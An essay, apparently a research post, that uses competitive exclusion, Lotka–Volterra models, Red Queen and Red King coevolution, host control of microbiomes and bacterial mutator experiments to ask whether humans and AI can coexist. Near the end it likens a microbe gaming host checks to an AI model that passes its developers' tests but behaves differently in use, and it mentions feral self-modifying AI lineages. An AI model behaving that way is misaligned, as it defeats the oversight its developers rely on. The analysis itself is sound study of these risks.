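The biologist Garrett Hardin (1960) stated the general rule in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*: "Complete competitors cannot coexist." If two populations live in the same place in exactly the same way, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the other will die out. Hardin compared them to two depositors at a bank that pays one of them 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes half of each account. The second depositor eventually holds all the money. If they start with equal sums and the bank pays interest yearly, the second depositor needs about 47,000 years to hold 99% of it.

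*Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem* (2022) points out that if the environment changes about as quickly as exclusion proceeds, one competitor may never exclude the other. Its simulations had the same settings and differed only in random events, yet some ended in exclusion within a season, while in others both species lasted more than a million generations.

Hardin acknowledged that no experiment could refute his principle. If two similar species go on living together, a believer concludes that they must differ in some way nobody has noticed yet. He defended the principle as one part of a larger theory, like Newton's first law, which nobody can test alone either. So the principle can't settle whether humans and AI can coexist until somebody measures how completely they compete. It can also be hard to predict which species will survive. Hardin describes more than a decade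 of experiments in which Thomas Park put two species of flour beetle together. One species always died out, but under some conditions it was not always the same one, however carefully Park's team controlled those conditions.

### Why growth rates drop out

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra wrote down the standard equations for two competitors. Let species 1 be the slow one and species 2 the fast one:

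dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × [1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂) / K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × [1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁) / K₂]

- N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and dN/dt is how fast each size changes over time.
- r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates per individual when there is no crowding at all.
- K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities, the sizes each population would reach alone.
- α₁₂ is the effect of one individual of species 2 on species 1, compared with the effect of one more individual of species 1. If α₁₂ is 0.5, two members of the fast species take up as much of the slow species' room as one of its own members does. α₂₁ is the same effect in the other direction.

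To find out whether the slow species survives, suppose that it has become very rare and that the fast species has filled the environment. Then N₁ is close to zero and N₂ equals K₂, so each member of the slow species contributes growth at the rate

r₁ × (1 − α₁₂K₂ / K₁)

This is positive, and the slow species recovers, if K₁ is greater than α₁₂K₂. The fast species' growth rate does not appear in the expression. The slow species' own growth rate only multiplies the bracket, so it affects how quickly the population recovers but not whether it does. A population that breeds a thousand times more slowly than its competitor can therefore still recover if it meets this condition.

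If K₁ is less than α₁₂K₂, the fast species normally wins. The exception is when each species, once established, would keep the other out. Then the winner is whichever species gets far enough ahead, so rapid growth can decide the outcome.

Growth rates can also affect which species wins if something keeps killing individuals, as happened in Gause's tubes. He estimated that a unit of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*, so a unit of *P. aurelia* had 0.61 times the effect of a unit of *P. caudatum*. Multiplying 0.61 by *P. aurelia*'s carrying capacity of 105 gives 64, which is also *P. caudatum*'s carrying capacity, so by these numbers neither species had an advantage. But Gause counted his animals by removing and destroying a tenth of each culture every day, and *P. aurelia* replaced its losses sooner. In the equations, a steady loss of 10% a day lowers the volume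 a species can sustain by about 13% at *P. caudatum*'s growth rate and 9% at *P. aurelia*'s, and that difference is enough to give *P. aurelia* the advantage.

The faster grower doesn't always win even then. In a related experiment, Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster but *P. aurelia* tolerated waste products better (*The influence of biologically conditioned media*, 1934). They concluded that *P. caudatum* had the advantage if the outcome depended on using food quickly, but that *P. aurelia* would replace it if the outcome depended on resisting waste.

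### Adding adaptation

The argument about AI depends on adaptation speed, not on the growth rate r. A species that adapts becomes better at finding food or learns to use a new kind, which changes its carrying capacity and its effect on other species.

Suppose both carrying capacities start at 100 and both α₁₂ and α₂₁ are 0.5. The slow species persists at first because K₁ (100) exceeds α₁₂K₂ (50), and the two populations settle at about 67 each. If the fast species then adapts so that K₂ grows by 3% a year, exclusion begins when α₁₂K₂ exceeds K₁.

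| What changes each year | When exclusion begins | Slow population after 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K₂ grows 3%, K₁ stays fixed | After about 23 years | 13 |
| K₂ grows 3%, K₁ grows 1% | After about 35 years | 42 |
| K₂ grows 3%, α₁₂ falls as fast as K₂ rises | Never | 58 |

The last column assumes that both populations stay close to their balance point. In the first row, the slow population loses four-fifths of its members before exclusion begins, so the failure of the condition is a poor warning of its decline. Adapting at a third of the competitor's speed delays exclusion by twelve years, and only the falling α₁₂ prevents it permanently.

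α₁₂ could plausibly fall as K₂ rises. If engineers halve the electricity that an AI instance needs, the same power supply can support twice as many instances, each taking half as much from other users. The product α₁₂K₂ stays the same, and humans lose nothing. If AI companies instead double their instances by outbidding households for existing power, K₂ doubles and α₁₂ does not fall. Companies could well do both, because cheaper AI makes it worthwhile to buy more electricity.

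Competing species sometimes evolve apart, which also lowers α₁₂. Where two similar birds share an island, for example, their beaks may diverge until they eat different seeds. Biologists call this character displacement. *Individual-based model for coevolving competing populations* treats it as one of the common outcomes of competition, and says that species more rarely coexist by becoming more alike. But *Slope Aspect Modulates Alpine Meadow Spatial Homogeneity Through Niche Differences* cites work in which competition limited divergence, and species instead quickly evolved larger differences in competitive ability. AI developers, by contrast, deliberately train models to do work that people already get paid for, which raises α₁₂, at least in the labor market.

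### Niche differences and fitness differences

Since 2000, many ecologists have thought about coexistence in terms that Peter Chesson introduced. In *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, Chesson separates two ways in which competitors can differ. They have a niche difference if they use different resources, and a fitness difference if one is better adapted to the place overall. Fitness here is a property of a whole species, not the number of copies one variant leaves. In the simplest model, it is the rate at which the species can gather resources, minus what it needs to maintain itself, divided by how sensitive its growth is to changes in supply.

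If ρ is the overlap in resource use, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, and κ₁ and κ₂ are the two species' fitnesses, the species coexist when

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

Hardin's principle is that when two species' niches overlap completely, any fitness advantage lets one exclude the other. If the overlap is two-thirds, the fitter species has to be more than one and a half times as fit to exclude the other. Chesson summarizes this by saying that a fitter species harms another only to the extent that they overlap.

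This is the condition from the Lotka–Volterra equations, written differently. In the example above, the overlap is 0.5 and the ratio of fitnesses is K₂/K₁, so the fast species must become twice as fit as the slow one to exclude it. If the slow species does not adapt at all, how long that takes depends on the overlap and on how fast the other adapts.

| Overlap | Fitness ratio needed for exclusion | Time if K₂ grows 3% a year | Time if K₂ grows 30% a year |
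| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 3.6 years | 5 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 23 years | 2.6 years |
| 0.1 | 10 | 78 years | 9 years |
| 0 | No ratio is enough | Never | Never |

If there is no overlap, the fast competitor cannot displace the slow one, however fast it improves. But with any constant overlap, even a small one, a competitor that keeps improving by a fixed percentage eventually wins, and a very fast one wins soon. A low overlap today is therefore reassuring only if it keeps falling or if the fast competitor stops growing. K₂ cannot grow forever, since AI runs on physical hardware and energy, but the equations don't guarantee that its growth will stop before the slow competitor is displaced.

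Experiments have had mixed results on whether differences in fitness or in niche matter more. In *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability*, researchers let a yeast and a bacterium evolve, and found that differences in fitness accounted for 48% of the variation in how strongly pairs coexisted, while differences in niche accounted for only 8.5%. They measured fitness as the carrying capacity of each species grown alone, which is close to K in the example. This gives some support to worries about AI's growing abilities, even where its needs differ from ours.

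The simple theory also makes exclusion look more common than it is. *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources* (Armstrong and McGehee, 1976) presents a model in which any number of species coexist on four resources. Earlier proofs that coexisting species cannot outnumber their resources had assumed that every species' growth rises in a straight line with its resources, which Armstrong and McGehee considered a very restrictive assumption.

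### Measuring the overlap between humans and AI

Ecologists measure niche overlap by how much competition slows growth. *Competition contributes to both warm and cool range edges* estimated how fast a plant population would grow alone and how fast it would grow when entering an area that a competitor had already filled. If competition lowers the logarithmic growth rate from 0.4 to 0.1, the loss is 75%. Small losses for both species indicate that their niches differ. Another test is to make a species rare and see whether it grows faster, as the plants in *The importance of niches for the maintenance of species diversity* (2009) did. A species that competes mostly with its own kind faces less competition when it is rare.

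Nobody can do this with humanity, but one could compare similar regions before and after AI arrives in large quantities. Energy is the most obvious resource to compare. The useful evidence would be whether households and other businesses use less electricity, or pay more for it, than they otherwise would have. The total that data centers consume is a poor measure of overlap because some of that power might not exist without them. If a data center draws 1,000 megawatts and its owner adds 900 megawatts of new supply, everyone else has 100 megawatts less. For land, the equivalent evidence would be homes and farms giving way to data centers and power plants, or people paying more for food and housing as a result.

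When an employer replaces a worker with AI, the worker loses income, but the money the employer pays for AI goes to the companies that provide it, and from there to other people. Humans are still competing with each other for income. AI would compete with humans for income in the ecologist's sense if AI systems, or firms that no human really controlled, kept the money and spent it on more computing power. To detect this, we would need to track where the income ends up as well as how many jobs disappear.

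Even good estimates of overlap would not predict the size of the human population very well. The equations assume that a population grows whenever it has room, but people in rich countries have fewer children than they could feed. The theory probably works better for resources and economic roles, which humans could lose first.

### When the environment moves too fast

AI could also harm humans without taking any resource from them, by changing their living conditions faster than they can adapt. Biologists have a separate set of models for this, in which the best value of some trait keeps changing and the population has to adapt to keep up. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande analyzed the basic version, and Lynch later extended it with Reinhard Bürger. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) clearly explains how it works.

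Think of the trait as heat tolerance in a warming climate. The best value rises by k units per generation, and the population's average lags behind it by L units. Four more steps lead to the fastest change the population can survive:

1. The lag reduces growth. A perfectly adapted population grows at the rate r_max per generation, and a lagging one grows at r_max − γL²/2, where γ measures how severely selection punishes distance from the best value.
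2. The lag also drives evolution. The average moves by σ²γL per generation, where σ² is the heritable variance of the trait, a measure of how much individuals differ genetically.
3. If the population moves more slowly than the best value, the lag increases, which speeds up evolution until the two move together. At that point σ²γL = k, so L = k/(σ²γ).
4. Putting this lag into the growth rate gives r_max − k²/(2σ⁴γ). Growth reaches zero at the critical rate:

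k_crit = σ² × √(2 × r_max × γ)

If the environment changes faster than the critical rate, the population falls so far behind that even its best-adapted members do badly, and it shrinks until it dies out. With σ² = 0.1, r_max = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, the critical rate is about 0.03 trait units per generation. At human generations of 25 to 30 years, a population could keep up with a change of one unit only if the change took at least 800 to 950 years.

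The formula does not include the cause of the change. A warming climate, a competitor or the population's own inventions could each move the best value, and the slow population fails if that value moves too fast. When the cause is another species that evolves in response, the two may enter a Red Queen race, which is a subject of coevolution theory. A competitor can make adaptation harder by shrinking the population, which reduces the variation available to selection. Kopp and Matuszewski note that a competitor can also help if it happens to push the population toward the new best value.

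Real populations can adapt only to slow change. Bürger and Lynch estimated that they can usually sustain a change of at most about 10% of a trait's standard deviation per generation. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, simulated about 120,000 populations with characteristics typical of wild species and found a limit of 2–4% or less. Only about 5% of the populations survived 240,000 generations of steady change. Pagel and colleagues consider species with generations longer than about four years especially vulnerable, and human generations are several times longer than that. Populations also do worse when they must adapt to many things at once. In *Global change, life‐history complexity and the potential for evolutionary rescue*, larvae and adults each have their own optimum to track,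 and the losses from the two lags add up.

These figures are for genetic change alone. *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment* (Chevin, Lande and Mace, 2010) added plasticity, the ability of individuals to adjust during their own lives. If plasticity provides nine-tenths of the change needed, genetic change has to provide only the remaining tenth, and the population can survive environmental change ten times as fast. Plasticity may also reduce population growth, so more of it is not always better. Learning is a form of plasticity, so Hawking's comparison of AI with slow biological evolution is decisive only for what people cannot learn to do, such as live without food or think a thousand times faster.

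### Evolutionary rescue after a sudden change

A population that falls too far behind a gradual change that continues forever never gets time to catch up, but it may get that time after a sudden change that then stops. In 1995 Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt modeled a population whose environment shifts so sharply that its members no longer replace themselves. The population shrinks, but the better-adapted members leave more offspring, and if average fitness climbs back above replacement soon enough, numbers recover, following a U-shaped curve over time. *How density dependence, genetic erosion and the extinction vortex impact evolutionary rescue* lists the conditions that made recovery most likely in their model: a large population, plenty of genetic diversity and a change that was not too severe.

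*Predicting the contribution of single trait evolution to rescuing a plant population* models a plant that suffers when snow melts early. If the snow melted very early every year, each generation would at first be only 88% as large as the one before. Without evolution, a population of 200 would fall below two plants, too few to reproduce, by the 38th generation. If the plant's leaves evolve, the expected population falls to 20, stays there from about generation 34 to generation 44, and then rises above its original size. But that is an average, and a population of 20 can easily die out by bad luck. With chance added to births and deaths, four of ten populations went extinct.

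When evolution fails to save a population, it seems to barely delay extinction, according to *Evolution and the duration of a doomed population*. A population that is still declining slowly may therefore be no closer to rescue than one that is not evolving at all.

Insects that survive pesticides are the best-known natural candidates for rescue, and *Evolutionary rescue in resistance to pesticides* attributes their resilience to huge, fast-growing populations. Humans are also numerous but breed slowly, and forty-four human generations would take at least 1,100 years. Anything that rescues humans from a sudden change caused by AI will have to be something they can learn and pass on much sooner than that.

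## Coevolution theory: when the slower partner gains

Most models in the previous section follow one population while a competitor or the climate changes around it. In coevolution, two populations each change in response to the other. Evolving faster is almost always an advantage between enemies, but when partners both gain from working together, the slower one sometimes ends up with the larger share.

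### Arms races between enemies

In 1973 the paleontologist Leigh Van Valen reported that, in the fossil record of a group such as the mammals, a genus that had existed for a long time was about as likely to die out as a young one. This was puzzling because older genera should have been safer if species simply became better adapted over time. Van Valen reasoned that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which are also adapting, so each species has to keep evolving just to stay as well adapted as it was. He named this the Red Queen hypothesis, after a character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

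*The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) models such a race as a game with two moves on each side. A host has defense A or B, and a parasite has attack C or D. The host wins if A meets C or B meets D, and the parasite wins otherwise. The loser can always do better by switching, so neither side stays ahead. A population that switches sooner spends less time behind. In the long run, this was true whether its speed came from short generations, frequent mutation, a large population or strong selection.

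If the two populations are otherwise alike, mutations are rare, and selection is strong, their formula reduces to r/(1 + r), the fraction of the time that a population leads when it produces new variants r times as fast as its enemy. Equally fast enemies each lead half the time, and a population that is ten times slower than its enemy leads 9% of the time. With 25 to 120 AI generations per human generation, humans would lead a hostile AI population only 1% to 4% of the time. This estimate assumes that people could respond only by changing their genes, and that each generation on either side had the same chance of finding the right response. The model also keeps both population sizes fixed, so it can't show whether the side that is usually behind would die out.

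A population that evolves slowly can partly make up for it if it has more to lose than its opponent. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs called this the life-dinner principle in 1979. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, but a fox that loses one only misses a meal, so selection for running fast is stronger in rabbits. The principle also holds in the model of Veller and colleagues. Favorable mutations take over at a rate roughly proportional to the strength of selection, so selection ten times as strong can offset generations ten times as long. But bacteria that divide every few hours go through tens of thousands of generations in one human generation, which is too many for any plausible difference in selection to offset.

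### Why slow hosts survive fast parasites

Long-lived animals have nevertheless lived with fast-evolving parasites for hundreds of millions of years, partly because they reproduce sexually. Parasites tend to adapt to whichever host genotypes are common. A host that clones itself gives its offspring a genotype that local parasites may already have adapted to, whereas sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' genes into new combinations (recombination). The host population can therefore draw on variation it already has instead of waiting for new mutations.

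Vertebrates also have an immune system that evolves inside the body. During an infection, the antibody genes in some white blood cells mutate about a million times faster than other genes, and the cells whose antibodies bind best to the invader multiply. These cells go through a generation in less than a day, inside an animal that may take decades to reproduce. Children inherit the ability to adapt this way but not the results, apart from some temporary antibodies from their mothers. Learning similarly lets humans adapt within a lifetime, but they can also teach their children what they have learned.

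Most parasites also need their hosts alive. Suppose each infected animal infects 1% of the uninfected animals per year, and an infection lasts half a year on average before the animal recovers or dies. An infected animal then infects 0.5% of the uninfected animals on average, so there must be at least 200 of them for each infection to lead to another. If the disease kills so many that fewer than 200 are left, each infection leads to less than one new infection on average, and the disease will usually die out before its host does.

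Sometimes this protection fails. A host population that starts small may die out by chance before the disease fades, and a sexually transmitted disease can keep spreading among very few animals because they seek each other out. The danger is especially great when the pathogen has a reservoir, another host species in which it can persist, often without doing much harm. Suppose a reservoir infects 10% of a rare species every year and half of those animals die. If the species can grow by at most 3% a year without the disease, it now shrinks by about 2% a year, and the infection rate doesn't fall as the species becomes rarer. The chytrid fungus has driven some frog species extinct partly because it can persist in more tolerant amphibians.

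An AI population that can't maintain itself without people is like a parasite without a reservoir. This dependence makes the host's extinction less likely, but it doesn't keep the host healthy, as thousands of years of malaria show.

### The Red King effect

Many species help each other. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, this changes the minus sign in front of α to a plus. If both carrying capacities are 100 and both α's are 0.5, the two populations settle at 200 each instead of 67, and their growth rates again make no difference. This holds only if the product of the α's is below 1. *Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* explains that with stronger mutual help, the populations in the model grow without limit or collapse. Neither partner displaces the other, but they can still be in conflict over how much each gives up to help the other.

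Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann asked in 2003 how the speed of evolution affects that conflict. They found that in some mutualisms the slower-evolving species gets the better deal, and called this the Red King effect. Biologists had long believed that evolving faster should always benefit a species, according to the Max Planck Society's announcement of the result, *Evolving slower gets you the bigger piece of the pie* (2003).

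A small game shows how it works. Members of two species meet in pairs, and each individual is either selfish or generous. A selfish individual earns 3 from a generous partner, who earns 1. Two generous individuals earn 2 each, and two selfish ones earn nothing. Let x be the selfish share of the slow species and y the selfish share of the fast one. In the slow species, a selfish individual earns 3(1 − y) on average and a generous one earns 2(1 − y) + y. The difference is 1 − 2y, so selfishness pays only if fewer than half of the partners are selfish. The same holds for the fast species, with x in place of y. If each strategy spreads in proportion to its advantage, then

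dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y)

dy/dt = v × y(1 − y)(1 − 2x)

where v is how many times faster the second species evolves.

If 60% of the slow species and 70% of the fast species are selfish, generous individuals do better in both, because both shares are above half. Both species then become less selfish until the selfish share of one falls below half. From then on, selfish individuals do better in the other species.

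If the two species evolve at the same speed, the first reaches the halfway point when 68% of the second are still selfish. The second species then becomes more selfish again until all its members are selfish, and it earns 3 while the first earns 1. If the second species evolves ten times faster, it reaches the halfway point when 58% of the first are still selfish, so the first species becomes selfish again and earns 3. The outcome switches when the second species evolves about 4.3 times as fast as the first (ln 0.84 / ln 0.96).

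Starting from mostly generous populations reverses this:

| Selfish at the start (slow, fast) | Speed of the second species | Slow species ends up with | Fast species ends up with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60%, 70% | Equal | 1 | 3 |
| 60%, 70% | Ten times faster | 3 | 1 |
| 40%, 30% | Equal | 3 | 1 |
| 40%, 30% | Ten times faster | 1 | 3 |

A species that evolves ten times faster than its partner reaches the halfway point first, whether most individuals on both sides start out selfish or generous. If most start out selfish, the faster species gives in first, but if most start out generous, it takes advantage of its partner before its partner can do the same.

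### When the effect holds

In this game the two kinds of start are equally common, so over all possible starts neither speed has an advantage. Bergstrom and Lachmann's own example has slightly different payoffs, which *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013) also uses. A selfish individual earns 2 from a generous partner, who earns 1, and two generous individuals earn 1.5 each. Selfish individuals then do better than generous ones only if more than two-thirds of the partners are generous. Both species start below that level in four-ninths of all possible starts and above it in one-ninth. In the rest, speed makes no difference. If one species evolves very much faster than the other, the slow one therefore gets the better deal from two-thirds of the starts. That is an advantage only if real partnerships are about equally likely to start anywhere, which nobody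 has shown.

Gokhale and Traulsen then let individuals interact in larger groups, as when many ants guard one butterfly larva in exchange for the sugary liquid it secretes. One generous individual is enough to produce the benefit for everybody, so selfish individuals do better unless generosity is very rare. With 20 players, they do better once about 6% of the partners are generous. If its partner is very much faster, the slow species then gets the better deal from only about 6% of starting points. Even at a speed ratio of eight, most starting points favored the fast species. People and AI systems don't interact only in pairs, so the two-player result may be a poor guide to them. In Gao, Li and Wang's model (*The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, 2015), rewards for cooperation, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can also switch the advantage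 from one side to the other.

Real populations are finite, so a harmful mutation occasionally spreads by chance and moves the pair from one outcome to the other. Veller and colleagues found that, as a result, if slow evolution helps in the short run, fast evolution often helps in the long run, and vice versa. Generation time and mutation rate had almost no effect on the long-run division unless mutations were frequent, because a population that mutates more often is more likely to move the pair both into an outcome and out of it, and the two effects cancel. Small differences in population size or in the strength of selection mattered far more.

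In this model, AI's short generations, the usual reason for expecting it to win, don't affect the long-run division of benefits. But when populations are large and selection is strong, the time needed to reach the long run grows exponentially. With billions of people, it would never arrive in practice, and the starting point would still determine the division.

The starting point matters much less if each host has its own population of partners. Damore and Gore (2011) show in *A Slowly Evolving Host Moves First in Symbiotic Interactions* that if the partners evolve much faster than the host, the result is the same as if the host moved first and the partners then responded. In the small game above, partners of a selfish host do best by being generous, because they earn 1 instead of 0, while partners of a generous host do best by being selfish. Selfish hosts therefore earn 3 while generous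 hosts earn 1, so selfish hosts spread.

In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann compare slow evolution to having one's hands tied in a negotiation. A side that can't give way forces the other to. Between enemies, however, moving first is a handicap, as it would be in rock-paper-scissors.

There is little evidence on whether evolving slowly has benefited species in real mutualisms. Rubin and Moreau (2016), in *Comparative genomics reveals convergent rates of evolution in ant–plant mutualisms*, sequenced three ant species that depend on a partnership with plants and four related species that do not. The plant-dependent ants' genomes had evolved faster. This doesn't refute the Red King effect, because slow evolution can benefit a population as a whole even while selection among its individuals favors faster evolution, as Veller and colleagues point out.

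### How a slow partner can exploit or control a fast one

A slow partner can do even better if it responds to what the fast one does. Frean and Abraham (2004), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, model a host and the microbes living inside it. Each side helps the other by an amount between 0 and 1. Full help takes c from the giver and gives b to the receiver. Suppose the host returns a fraction m of whatever help it gets. A microbe that gives an amount s then gains bms − cs, so it benefits from giving more as long as m is greater than c/b. Fast-evolving microbes will soon give full help, and the host only needs to keep m just above c/b.

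With b = 4 and c = 1, the host returns slightly more than a quarter of the help it receives. It earns almost 3.75, and the microbes earn barely more than nothing. If both had helped fully, each would have earned 3. In simulations of 100 hosts with 25 microbes each, hosts like this took over, and after about 20 host generations the microbes were earning less than a tenth as much as the hosts.

This might explain some odd partnerships. Rhizobia, the bacteria that supply peas and beans with nitrogen, reproduce well in soil, but most hardly reproduce inside the plant's roots. *The Evolution of Extortion* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion about strategies that secure an unequal share of the gains from cooperation. These strategies can't be the final outcome of evolution within a single population, but they can emerge in the slower-evolving of two populations.

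A host can exploit its microbes less if they can leave for another host. Frean and Abraham compare them to employees, who put up with less if they can leave for another company. For cooperation to last, the host must also respond to each microbe separately. When hosts in the simulation responded only to the microbes' average behavior, cooperation collapsed on both sides, because a microbe that stopped helping lost almost nothing.

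The human gut poses the same problem on a larger scale. In *The Evolution of the Host Microbiome as an Ecosystem on a Leash*, Foster, Schluter and colleagues argue that gut microbes have no built-in tendency to help us. A strain that spends energy making a nutrient for its host divides more slowly, so strains that don't make it can outcompete it. They argue that the microbes are mostly helpful or harmless because the host controls them. The host influences which microbes arrive, for example through breast milk, which contains sugars that babies can't digest but some bacteria can. Mucus and antimicrobial proteins keep most bacteria away from the body's tissues. The host also monitors what microbes do and feeds or attacks them accordingly, much as a bean plant cuts off nutrients to root nodules whose bacteria supply no nitrogen.

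In *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes*, Sharp and Foster (2022) tested this idea in a model by varying the number of microbial generations in one host lifetime. Without host control, more generations gave selfish strains longer to outgrow helpful ones, and cooperation collapsed. With host control, more generations made cooperation more robust, because the host's selection had longer to work. So the microbes' speed strengthened whichever kind of selection was acting on them. The genetic data fit the model. Bacteria living in hosts have tended to lose their flagella, the whip-like tails that immune systems detect, and to keep making butyrate, which feeds cells in the gut.

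In the model, control failed when microbes could keep the trait that the host checked but give up the helpful behavior that went with it. Control would fail in the same way if an AI model passed its developers' tests but behaved differently in use. Control could also disappear because it had worked too well. If every microbe was cooperative and no new strains arrived, hosts that put no resources into control did better than those that did. The firm Hendrycks describes, which stops checking its AI after months without an error, makes the same mistake, even though new AI models arrive all the time.

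The analogy with humans and AI has a weakness, though. Foster and colleagues expect the host to be in control because it is one host with many microbes, so it can influence all of them and gains from doing so. Humanity is divided into competing companies and countries, any of which may gain from loosening its own control over AI.

### Rainey's merger hypothesis

A host and its gut microbes are separate lineages, even when the host closely controls the microbes. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey thinks humans and AI could go further and become a unit that reproduces as one, as happened when free-living bacteria became mitochondria. This would require human-AI pairs to meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and differential reproduction.

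Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that society could make human-AI pairs heritable with a simple rule, without building AI into human genes. Everyone would have to carry an AI device, and each child would receive one loaded with the contents of a parent's device. He expects selection would then make each partner more dependent on the other, until the pairs stayed together without the rule.

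An experiment with bacteria shows how an outside rule can create selection on groups. Rainey's colleagues grew red and green bacteria together in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of these communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they randomly chose which communities to keep, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mixture, the slower red bacteria survived too.

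Rainey's later article, *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), distinguishes three ways AI might become part of human evolution. First, AI that doesn't reproduce could still change which people have the most children, but this alone would not create a joint lineage. Second, AI systems that did reproduce could form partnerships with humans, as separate species do, and the partners would need ways to police each other. Third, parents could pass AI on to their children, as in Rainey's original proposal.

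The inheritance condition is much harder to meet than the simple rule suggests. Rainey says that people and their gut microbes would evolve as one unit if babies got all their microbes from their mothers and picked up no others later. AI is very far from this because a few companies supply the same models to millions of people and replace them within months. A child's AI will probably resemble a classmate's much more than the one the child's parents grew up with. Parents can pass settings and personal data to their children, but for people and AI to evolve as one unit, those settings and data would have to affect how many children people have, in a consistent direction over many human generations.

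Businesses could meet the conditions sooner, because they don't have to wait for people to have children. Rainey suggests that a company might encode its routines and knowledge in an AI system, copy the system to new sites and recruit new people to work with it. The new organizations would resemble the old one, and competition would favor those that copied themselves most reliably. People would then keep their places to the extent that they followed the AI's routines.

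In every known merger of this kind, the parts lost much of their independence. Rainey warns that the lineage that starts a merger may not end up controlling it. Humans could become like mitochondria, which have lost most of their genes and work under the control of the cell's nucleus.

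## Laboratory experiments with fast and slow evolving populations

Bacteria can go through hundreds of generations in a few weeks, so biologists can put a fast-adapting population together with a slow one and see which survives. In most such experiments the two populations belong to the same species and live on the same food, so the design guarantees that they compete.

### When faster mutation wins

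Biologists call a strain of bacteria a mutator if a genetic defect makes it mutate much faster than normal. A mutator acquires useful mutations sooner than a normal strain, but it also acquires more harmful ones, which are far more common. *Competition Between High and Low Mutating Strains of Escherichia coli* (Chao and Cox, 1983) describes experiments in which a mutator strain of this gut bacterium competed with a nearly identical normal strain for a limited supply of glucose. The two strains grew together in 11 chemostats, vessels into which fresh liquid flows constantly.

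When the strains started in equal numbers, their ratio changed little for several days, and then the mutators took over. This delay shows that they took over because a better-growing mutant appeared among them and spread, not because they grew faster from the beginning.

The mutators won in all seven chemostats where they started as more than about one in 14,000 of the bacteria, and lost in the four where they were rarer. Chao and Cox estimated that one in 300,000 mutators already carried a useful mutation at the start, compared with one in 50 million normal bacteria. Each chemostat held 12 billion bacteria. If one in a million was a mutator, the 12,000 mutators probably had no useful mutations, while about 240 of the normal bacteria had one. The best mutants of both strains also had about the same growth advantage. So mutating faster gave each mutator a higher chance of a useful mutation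 but didn't make those mutations better, and a slower population could compensate by being large enough.

*Selection on mutators is not frequency-dependent* argues that the threshold is due to chance. In its simulations, a single run that started with very few mutators typically lost them, but the average over many runs showed no threshold. Any one small population of mutators will probably fail, but if there are enough such populations, one may well succeed, and the same could be true of feral AI.

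Other experiments confirm that mutators can outcompete normal strains quickly. In *Inactivation of a Mismatch-Repair System Diversifies Genotypic Landscape of Escherichia coli*, mutators reduced the normal strain to less than 0.1% in all four mixed cultures within about 200 generations.

### What a high mutation rate costs

*Taux de mutation et adaptation des bactéries au tube digestif* (Giraud, Fons and Taddei, 2003) describes similar contests inside mice that had no other microbes. Mutators won when each mouse received about 10,000 bacteria of each strain, and lost when they made up only one in 5,000. The researchers then repaired the defective gene in a mutator that had competed for 42 days, so that its descendants mutated at the normal rate. These bacteria still beat the normal strain, and sooner than the mutators had. The mutations they had already accumulated were enough for them to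 win without a high mutation rate.

According to the team's earlier report, *Costs and benefits of high mutation rates* (2001), the benefit of a high mutation rate disappeared once the bacteria had adapted to the gut. Weitzman (2001), in *Benefits of mutation*, notes that the mutators' advantage appeared within the first two weeks. Meanwhile, the mutators were losing abilities they did not need in the gut, a loss that Giraud and colleagues call genetic amnesia. Many could no longer make all their own amino acids. This did no harm in the gut, where amino acids were plentiful, but it stopped them from growing in a simpler medium. Mutators also competed less well when they had to colonize new mice.

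How soon a high mutation rate becomes harmful depends on the conditions. After 400 days in mice, none of Giraud's mutator populations had returned completely to a low mutation rate. *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria* followed *E. coli* in four mice for 190 days, or about 3,600 generations, and found that harmful mutations did not reduce fitness much. But in *Normal Mutation Rate Variants Arise in a Mutator (Mut S) Escherichia coli*, bacteria with normal mutation rates appeared within 1,300 generations, although their mutator ancestors had lost a repair gene entirely and could not regain it by mutation.

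Slowing down can also happen in stages. In the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, which Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli*, one population evolved a high mutation rate and later a lower one. According to the experiment's website, halving the high rate removes half the harm but still leaves 50 times as many useful mutations as the original rate would supply.

More mutation doesn't always mean faster adaptation. In *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) evolved strains with four different mutation rates, the highest up to 100 times normal, for 3,000 generations and found that high rates limited adaptation.

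Giraud and colleagues expect mutators to do best where every change is new, as when a patient receives one antibiotic after another, and worst where old conditions return. Bacteria can also evolve to change quickly without all the drawbacks of being mutators. Barnett and Rainey (2025) forced populations of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch back and forth between two states. According to *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, one lineage evolved a short DNA repeat that mutated very easily and reversibly, so the lineage could mutate fast where that helped without having to do so in the rest of its genome.

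Rapid change is probably less harmful to AI developers than to mutators. A new model may lose abilities that nobody thought to test, but its developer can restore the old weights. A feral lineage that kept modifying itself might have no such backup.

### A lineage that was behind and overtook its rivals

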